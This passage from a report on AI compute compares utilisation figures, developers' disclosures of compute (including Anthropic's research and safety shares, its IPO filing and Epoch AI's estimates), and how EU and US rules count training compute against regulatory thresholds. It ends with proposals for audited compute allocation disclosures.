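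Cast AI measured its customers' clusters before they had made any of the improvements it sells, when they had most to gain. It also profits when businesses believe that they waste GPUs. The 5% may still be accurate, but an independent sample might give a different result. TechRadar also does not define the measure. If it is Nvidia's GPU utilisation, the GPUs had nothing running on them 95% of the time. If it is SM activity, a program could have been running all day on a small part of each chip. The average could also give a cluster with one GPU the same weight as a cluster with a thousand.

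TechRadar concludes that businesses pay for about 20 times as much GPU capacity as they use. This figure is 100% divided by 5% utilisation, and it treats every quiet hour and safety margin as unnecessary. A business that serves customers from a single GPU can't rent a twentieth of it at night unless its cloud company offers shared GPUs. One organisation in the sample reached 49% on its H200s and 30% on its H100s, so higher utilisation was possible for at least some of this work.

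In September 2026, VentureBeat surveyed 102 people who worked for, or were consultants to, organisations with at least 100 employees. The *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that 81% of those running AI in production said that the GPUs they used were idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August.

The 81% is a share of respondents, not of GPU time. A business whose GPUs are idle 50% of the time would give the same answer as one whose GPUs are idle 95% of the time. With about 100 respondents, random variation alone could move the result by eight percentage points in either direction. The answers are also impressions or internal estimates, not readings from chips. Only 22% of all respondents said their organisation rigorously tracked the return on its AI infrastructure, and only 10% had a figure that their finance department had approved, so many may not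 have measured idle time carefully either.

Neither source covers the companies that train the most advanced models. A business that keeps a few GPUs for an internal assistant has no large training runs to schedule overnight, and its GPUs can easily have more quiet hours than busy ones. The table groups the section's main figures by workload because percentages based on different measures can't be ranked.

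| Figure | Measure | Workload and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% to 43% | MFU in steady training, 16-bit peak | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Meta |
| 35% | MFU over all GPU-hours, 16-bit peak | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Calculated from Meta's totals |
| 39% | Share of 16-bit peak, if the GPUs were H100s | Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Calculated from Meta's announcement |
| 21%; about 14% | MFU in steady training; over the whole period; both 16-bit peak | Beam, 2026 | Reflection; calculated from its figures |
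| About 11% | MFU, with jobs, hours and peak unclear | xAI, 2026 | The Information, from one anonymous source |
| 43% and 46% | Not stated; possibly MFU of single older runs | Meta and Google | Mujtaba |
| No measured figure | Expected to be lower than in final runs | Research experiments, 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 82% | Average number of serving nodes ÷ peak number | DeepSeek's service, one day in February 2025 | Calculated from DeepSeek's disclosure |
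| 21% | Share of 16-bit peak, without attention | DeepSeek's service, the same day | Calculated from DeepSeek's disclosure |
| Can be below 50% | Lowest demand of the day ÷ highest demand | Runway's service, 2026 | Dorsey and Kafonek |
| 29% | SM activity, averaged over the cluster | Princeton research cluster, ten days in autumn 2024 | *Plenty of Room in the Middle* |
| 5% | "GPU utilisation", not defined | Business clusters in the cloud, 2026 | Cast AI, a vendor, as reported by TechRadar |
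| 81% of respondents | Say that their GPUs are idle at least half the time | Businesses with AI in production, September 2026 | VentureBeat |

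## What AI developers have disclosed about their compute

AI developers disclose more about how much compute they have, and what they use it for, than about how busy it is. They report it in dollars, gigawatts, chips, GPU-hours or percentages of research compute. Outsiders have to convert these units to compare two companies, which adds uncertainty.

### Anthropic's research compute

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed three measures: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic also gave its own current values. It plans to update them regularly, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

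The best-known allocation figure is that about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. The 6% is a share of research and development compute, which excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety work's share of all Anthropic's compute was lower than 6%.

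Press accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni's Reuters report describes it as the safety share within research that AI carried out itself. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not that research concerned safety. Ghaffary writes in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares, so it supports the Reuters version. Reuters and Bloomberg also published within a day of the post, whereas EconoTimes published five weeks later. The Reuters version is more likely, but three second-hand accounts aren't enough to confirm it.

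The two versions have different consequences. If 12% is the safety share of AI-led research and 6% is the share of all research, then AI-led research took at most half of the research compute, because a larger part would push the overall share above 6%. If it took a fifth, the safety share of the remaining research was 4.5%:

(0.06 − 0.2 × 0.12) ÷ 0.8 = 0.045

If the EconoTimes version is correct, readers can't infer anything about safety work from the 12% figure. Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August doesn't help determine which version is correct, because it describes a share of work rather than compute and covers a different month.

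Ghaffary's wording is also looser than Soni's. "Computing resources" could include the chips used to serve customers, and "safety monitoring" suggests systems that monitor AI models in use, while Soni refers to safety work within research.

Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted research that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. The effect depends on how much compute this research used. If it used 4% of research compute and Anthropic had split that evenly between the two categories, the safety share would have been 8% instead of 6%.

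Neither Soni nor Ghaffary reports whether Anthropic measured compute in accelerator-hours, cost or FLOP, or how it treated idle chips, which could change the result a great deal. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 research accelerators, a large training run uses 50, and other work uses the rest. If the run ends and its accelerators sit idle for a week, the safety share for that week is still 6% of all accelerators but 12% of those in use, although safety researchers have gained nothing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose audited disclosures, and their example avoids this ambiguity by listing idle compute as a separate share.

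In September, the figures were Anthropic's own estimates. The company planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such measures. It also expected the figures to change if AI developers agreed to slow down together.

### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing breaks down compute by cost instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of two years. The outlet itself estimated the rows for free access and research.

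| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Customers' share of the total, at most | 44% | 27% |

A company can face legal action for false statements in such a document, so its dollar totals are more trustworthy than figures in a blog post. But the categories are broad. The research row includes Claude's work for Anthropic's staff, so the 66% in that row is not the share that went to training. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. If research also took 66% of compute in the July sample week, safety research would have taken about 4% of Anthropic's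 total compute (0.06 × 0.66), but the 66% is a share of spending and the unit of the 6% is unclear.

A share of spending equals a share of accelerator-hours only if every hour costs the same. Epoch AI cites August 2025 prices from the research firm SemiAnalysis of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 an hour for Nvidia's newer GB200. A company that spent $1 million on each would get about 769,000 hours on H100s and 303,000 on GB200s. The GB200s would account for half of the spending but only 28% of the hours. They would provide about half of the peak arithmetic capacity, because each counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents.

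Price doesn't always track peak speed this closely. An hour on an H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100, cost $1.60. Prices can differ far more between contracts. Epoch AI reports that Google rents 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX for $920 million a month. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the H100 price of the previous year. Anthropic says the short-term compute it buys when demand exceeds its capacity usually costs more per unit. If it bought this compute mainly for customers and counted the cost as part of serving them, serving customers would make up a larger share of its compute spending than of its compute hours.

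The step from hours to FLOP adds another difference, because serving customers usually achieves a lower share of peak arithmetic than training. At the efficiencies calculated earlier for DeepSeek, 21% in serving and 35% in training, a company that devoted 27% of its peak capacity to customers and the rest to training would perform only about 18% of its operations for customers:

(0.27 × 0.21) ÷ (0.27 × 0.21 + 0.73 × 0.35) ≈ 0.18

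An idle chip also costs as much as a busy one. Anthropic records the expense as compute becomes available to it, and states that its compute base did not fluctuate with demand in the same period. The $8.95 billion therefore includes the cost of any idle time, but the breakdown does not list that cost separately. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

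Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute comes closer to measuring use. It rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so when demand surged, revenue grew much faster than cost. Customers may have used chips that had been idle, but higher prices or more efficient software would also have raised the ratio. A shift of compute from research to customers probably didn't cause the rise, since the share of spending that went to serving customers fell.

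Anthropic also writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with customers wanting more than it can supply. Its purchases of expensive short-term compute support this. But the shortage results partly from its own priorities, since at least 66% of its spending went to research and internal use, and it could have served more customers by doing less research.

A company can be short of compute while some of its accelerators are idle. A service can run out of capacity each morning and have some to spare each night, and Anthropic's stricter usage limits for subscribers in the busiest hours suggest this pattern. Inefficiency can also cause a shortage, because a company whose software wastes half of each chip's time reaches its limit sooner. When a company describes demand in a share-offering document, it is also asking investors to support very large purchases.

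Tom's Hardware estimates that the compute deals named in the document total about $782–807 billion, spread over the years to 2036. Much of that capacity doesn't exist yet. Under its contracts, Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the compute, so its future spending will also be a poor measure of utilisation. The document lists the types of chip but not their proportions or any capacity in gigawatts.

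### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed its year-end computing capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, reporting 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and roughly 1.9 GW for 2025. These totals don't show what share of the capacity was in use. Epoch AI believes they most likely refer to the peak power draw of the computing equipment. If so, they are an upper limit on the equipment's power use, which can be much lower when chips are idle.

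Epoch AI converts the power into H100e in four steps:

1. It adjusts the 1,900 megawatts (MW) for rounding and possible error. It also allows a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other building overheads, which would leave less power for computing. The median result is 1,950 MW, with a 90% range from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
2. It divides the power that OpenAI added each year among types of Nvidia chip in proportion to Nvidia's sales, with a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for installation.
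3. It divides each type's power by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. This is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a GB200.
4. It converts the chips into H100e and adds them up.

The median estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If OpenAI had used only H100s, 1,950 MW would have powered about 1.34 million of them. The same power would have run about 933,000 GB200s, which count as 2.36 million H100e.

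Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It estimated the rate of spending at each year's end from these totals and divided that rate by the price of an H100e-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method requires inferring a year-end rate from an annual total.

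Agreement between the two methods makes the estimate of capacity more credible, but neither could detect idle chips. Epoch AI's formula for Anthropic at the end of 2024 makes this plain:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The formula uses all 8,760 hours in a year, so it counts every hour that a company pays for, however busy the chips were. With spending of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 an hour, it gives about 209,000 H100e.

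Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, and equates this with roughly 900,000 H100e. This treats a share of spending as a share of chips, which is accurate only if OpenAI paid about the same per H100e for research as for serving customers.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute at about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Readers could mistake this share for a utilisation rate, since both are percentages of a stock of chips.

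### Other developers

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers. The width of each range depends largely on what the company has disclosed.

| Developer | Main evidence | Million H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Estimates of Google's chips and of DeepMind's share | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | A competitor's estimate of its power | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
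| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Estimates of Meta's chips and of the laboratory's share | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Company statements about numbers of chips | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

**Anthropic.** The 1.4 GW power figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors. Epoch AI widened its range because OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small. Anthropic's size relative to OpenAI depends on the unit. It had about 74% of OpenAI's power and 68% of its H100e at the end of 2025, but its cloud spending that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of it. It also relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which may have been cheaper, and the two companies may have counted their costs differently.

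**Google.** Google has told investors that it split its machine-learning compute about evenly between its cloud business and everything else in 2025. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, uses some of both halves. The cloud half includes requests from businesses to Google's Gemini models, and the other half includes DeepMind's research. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's overall share at 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. That would leave only about a tenth of the total for consumer chatbots, advertising, search and all other uses outside the cloud business. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Google's own figure.

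Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. The category includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy, and Google pays less for its own TPUs than other developers pay to rent GPUs. An outsider therefore can't divide the total by a market price to find the number of chips.

In early 2025, Meta told investors that most of its capital spending for the year would support its core business. This suggests that recommendation systems received most of its AI compute, but capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI. In an example from Epoch AI, 51% of capital spending goes to the core business and 70% goes to AI. If the 49% outside the core business all went to AI, the core business's AI systems would receive only 21% of capital spending, or 30% of the spending on AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,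 promised the new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but did not give a number or say who counts as a researcher.

The range for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because SpaceX has disclosed chip counts for its Colossus data centres. It also stated in its share-offering document that the two sites provide about 1.0 GW. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much of one expansion was running at the end of 2025 and how much compute the company rented elsewhere. Outsiders learned of the company's reported MFU of about 11% only through a leak, and could not have calculated it from these figures.

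### Hours and chips in model documentation

Some developers publish the GPU-hours of a single training run, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3. Readers can combine this figure with the model's size and training data to calculate the MFU, so it is more informative about utilisation than any of the company-wide disclosures. Readers can also notice a gross error without an outside auditor, because the hours, the number of operations and the speed of the chips must be consistent with each other.

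A single training run uses a small part of a company's compute. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 248,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for advanced AI work at the end of 2024, enough for almost 2.2 billion H100e-hours a year. The run would have taken about 1.4% of that, or between 0.7% and 2.8% across Epoch AI's range. Its share of the capacity Meta had during the run was higher, because the company was still adding chips, but most of that capacity would still have gone to other work.

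Many developers don't disclose even the type of chip they used for training. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the roughly 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They searched each model's description page, code and any linked paper for signs of the hardware used in training. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any chip for more than 40%.

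The true rate of disclosure is probably lower than these numbers. The program that sorted the models treated a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, even though a developer may mention it only to explain how to run the finished model. Where the evidence was weaker, a language model made the decision. The program also missed some disclosures, because it did not look for some smaller chip makers, such as Cerebras, and because some Chinese companies name their hardware only in announcements in Chinese.

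Readers can also learn little from a sample of popular downloads about the companies with the largest clusters, because many of them keep their best models closed. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models, and that some of those entries do not come from the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used chips from several makers, but neither states which chips trained which model. Without the chip type, readers can't convert a total of GPU-hours into a number of arithmetic operations.

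OpenAI has begun to disclose how well its trained models predict text they have not seen before, a measure called perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the scores and proposes perplexity as a basis for comparing developers. On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8. A model can score better because it had more compute, better data or a better training method, so an outsider can't infer the compute from the score.

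### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR received internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain.

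The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This would be true even if Anthropic's training compute had tripled every year, both before and after October 2025. The finding is also compatible with the fivefold rise in spending on research and internal use between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, since much of that money may have paid for experiments and internal agents. Training compute normally means the total operations in a training run, which depend on both the number of chips and how well the developer uses them, so the finding is not enough to determine either one separately.

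Readers can't check the conclusion themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

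METR is also not fully independent. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research. Even so, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

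The review was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September. McCandlish also announced that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress.

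## What laws require developers to report

AI laws use compute mainly to determine which models need closer oversight. Developers therefore have to count the operations that went into a model, or check whether they exceed a threshold. None of the rules below requires developers to report how busy their clusters are.

| Rule | Quantity | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification of a large model | Total training FLOP | Only as a possible step in the estimate |
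| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Computing resources and energy used for a model | Not required |
| EU data-centre reporting | Energy use and equipment capacity of a site | Not required |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Computing power of a cluster, with a threshold for its theoretical maximum speed | Not required |
| US rule proposed in 2024 | Total computing power of a cluster | Not required |
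| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Whether a model took more than 10^26 operations | Not required |

### The EU's thresholds

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They use two thresholds for training compute:

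- **10^23 FLOP.** A model above this level normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this level, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

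A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the second threshold, or after learning that it will. Developers reserve compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes the estimation method. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring the total, because later training of the same model also counts toward it.

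Developers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation covering computing resources and energy consumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Some openly released models are exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

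The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, when few models were near it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

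### What the training total includes

For the 10^25 threshold, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

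The European Commission lets developers leave out several other uses of compute:

- tests of the finished model's abilities and safety
- exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs help to train the new one, a technique called distillation
- recomputation of activations to save memory

Even a complete set of these totals would cover only part of a developer's computing. The EU count would include final training runs and some other work, such as generating private synthetic data, but not exploratory experiments or any of the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024.

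### Utilisation in the EU estimate

Developers can estimate the total in any reasonable way, and the guidelines describe two methods. The first is based on the model's structure and doesn't require a utilisation figure. For some large dense models, this method is the usual count of six operations per parameter per token. The restriction to dense models matters because applying the formula to all the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture of experts, would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

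The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U its average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. It uses the 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, as the guidelines do in their own H100 example:

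Operations at full peak speed: 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP

At 30% utilisation: 2.56 × 10^25 × 0.30 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At 45% utilisation: 2.56 × 10^25 × 0.45 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Raising the assumed utilisation from 30% to 45% increases the estimate by half and puts the model above the 10^25 threshold. The estimate crosses the threshold at about 39% utilisation, which is between the lowest and highest MFU figures for Llama 3.1 405B.

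The European Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total can be up to about 1.0 × 10^25. A true utilisation of 45% would put the total 50% above the estimate, which is outside the margin. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 could have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, so it could stay within the margin and still fail to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. The margin applies to the developer's "best judgement", and the developer has to document its assumptions and uncertainties, so it can't simply choose the lowest convenient figure.

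The guidelines define U only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", but the formula works only if U is a share of peak arithmetic throughput, such as MFU. Nvidia's "GPU utilisation" would be the wrong input because it measures the share of time in which any program is executing. If the developer in the example entered a reading of 95%, it would report 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the result at 30%. MFU also fits the guidelines better than hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) because the EU count, like MFU, leaves out recomputation.

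U and L must also cover the same hours. For Llama 3.1 405B, multiplying Meta's total GPU-hours by the 16-bit peak and the steady MFU of 41%, which excludes interruptions, gives about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The overestimate is within the 30% margin, but a similar mistake could put the estimate for a smaller model over the threshold.

The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50% in its examples, without giving a basis for it. One example is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on A100s. At an assumed peak of 300 teraFLOP/s, 50% utilisation gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold for general-purpose models. At 45%, the result would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below it. The Commission used this model and seven others to choose the threshold, but most of the other estimates came from the first method, which does not depend on utilisation.

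The AI Office can detect some errors by comparing the two methods. If the model in the H100 example is dense, with 100 billion parameters and 19.2 trillion training tokens, the first method gives 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. An assumed utilisation of 30% would then be clearly too low. This check works only if the developer reports parameters and tokens honestly, and it can't reveal a training run that the developer hasn't declared. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs.

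### Energy reports

The energy figure in a model's documentation is weak evidence of utilisation. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says in *Energy and resource efficiency* that developers who don't know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources they used. An energy figure produced this way isn't an independent check on the compute figure.

The EU has a separate reporting scheme for data centres. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report annually on their sites, including energy and water use, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. As adopted in 2024, the regulation does not require them to report how busy the servers are.

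An analyst with access to a site's figures could calculate the average electrical load of its computing equipment by dividing the energy it consumed by the most it could have consumed. Equipment with an installed power of 100 megawatts could use up to 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, so if it used 600, its average load was about 68%. This is not the share of time that the chips were computing, because accelerators also draw power while idle. The figures also cover a whole site, which may serve many customers, whereas a developer may rent chips at many sites.

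### The US executive order and the proposed rule

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect information about large models and computing clusters. Companies that acquired or owned a large cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The order defined a large cluster by its theoretical maximum speed. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) includes a clause on foreign customers who train models on US cloud services. Until the department set its own conditions, this clause covered models that needed more than 10^26 operations and a cluster that met three conditions:

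- its machines were in a single data centre
- the network between them ran at over 100 gigabits per second
- it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training

The order set the same speed threshold for cluster owners. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or about 51,000 at their eight-bit peak. The clause did not state a number format, so a developer with 70,000 H100s could have read it as either covering or excluding its cluster. The threshold also applied only to clusters in a single data centre, so two linked sites with a maximum of 6 × 10^19 operations per second each would both have fallen below it, even though their combined speed exceeded it.

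Whether a cluster met the definition did not depend on how busy it was. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. At 35% utilisation, it would need 33 days.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September, it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports on activities in the past quarter and plans for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to file seven more quarterly reports without changes. The government would have kept the information confidential, so the public would not have learned any company's capacity from it.

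The bureau wanted to know which US companies were developing advanced models or had the hardware to do so. Theoretical capacity is a reasonable measure for that purpose, since an idle cluster can start training a model at any time, but it would not have shown how much of that capacity each company was using.

The rule never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal that November. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

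### State laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither document has to give the number of operations, the size of the developer's clusters or their utilisation. Larsen and Dean suggest that developers could include audited compute disclosures in these frameworks.

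New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and does not require developers to report utilisation. Under both laws, a developer needs to know only whether a model is above the threshold, so a total of 2 × 10^26 has the same legal effect as 2 × 10^27. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 has no formula or error margin, so developers have to decide for themselves how to treat doubtful cases such as recomputation.

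### Principles for counting compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for such decisions. They are meant to prevent developers from making a model look smaller than it is, without discouraging safety work. The paper was written before the EU guidelines appeared, and its principles were not designed for a particular law.

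Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses for a model, including experiments, discarded versions and the training of parent models. Otherwise, a developer could move much of the work into activities that aren't counted. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The company had used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to improve V3, but the reported cost did not include R1's training. The EU guidelines would also leave out R1's training.

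Casper and colleagues also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers exclude recomputation and discarded branches of development. The EU guidelines exclude recomputation too. A model trained with full recomputation that has 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the EU method would have about 1.07 × 10^25 if the recomputation were counted, enough to cross the threshold.

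Recomputation does not make a model more capable, so there is good reason to exclude it from a threshold meant to identify capable models. Including it would give two identical models different totals if one developer had less memory per chip and so recomputed more. But a count that includes recomputation is closer to what the hardware did, so an inspector could compare it more directly with readings from the chips.

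Counting everything also makes it unclear which model some of the compute belongs to. If an experiment improves three models, a developer could assign its compute to one of them, split it among them, or count it three times. Counting it three times would make each model's total complete, but the totals would no longer add up to the company's compute. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable because research projects within a company overlap.

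Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work that reduces risks to society without improving capabilities, such as testing for national security risks, so that developers are not penalised for doing more testing. But much research both reduces risks and improves capabilities, and a developer near a threshold would benefit from labelling it as safety work. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to justify each exclusion in a form that an auditor can check.

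They would allow reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable, for example when a developer uses another company's closed model. They compare this with financial accounting, in which companies estimate the fair value of some assets. Regulators could publish acceptable methods and margins of error, as the Commission later did. But an honest mistake and a convenient assumption can produce the same number. In the H100 example, whether a developer assumes 38% or 40% utilisation could determine which side of the threshold it falls on.

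To make such choices visible, Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report that explains every estimate and exclusion. A developer that used the hardware method would have to justify the utilisation it assumed, and a regulator could then compare that figure with those for similar training runs. The EU's notification already describes the method but does not list everything the developer left out.

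They also propose separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer could avoid a single threshold by changing its mix of data written by people, which are expensive but need almost no compute, and data generated by a model, which are cheap but need a lot. Costs are also easier to audit when a developer buys services from another company. However, prices differ between contracts, and a developer that owns its chips must decide how much of their purchase price to assign to one model. Casper and colleagues exclude hardware purchases from their definition of development and do not explain how to make the costs of owners and renters comparable.

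## Proposals for audited compute disclosures

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, proposed that AI developers regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026) calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. A week later, Larsen and Dean described how a company could produce them. The disclosures are the first part of a plan for "pacing", which Lifland defines as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. The second part is to move compute away from research that makes models more capable.

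### From the log to the report

Larsen and Dean want each company to keep a database with an entry for every workload it runs. Each entry would list the workload's GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with other fields that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Person or account | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; jobs and agents that it started |
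| Customers' requests | Customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens, text, whether the exchange feeds into training |
| The company's own use of its models | Access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
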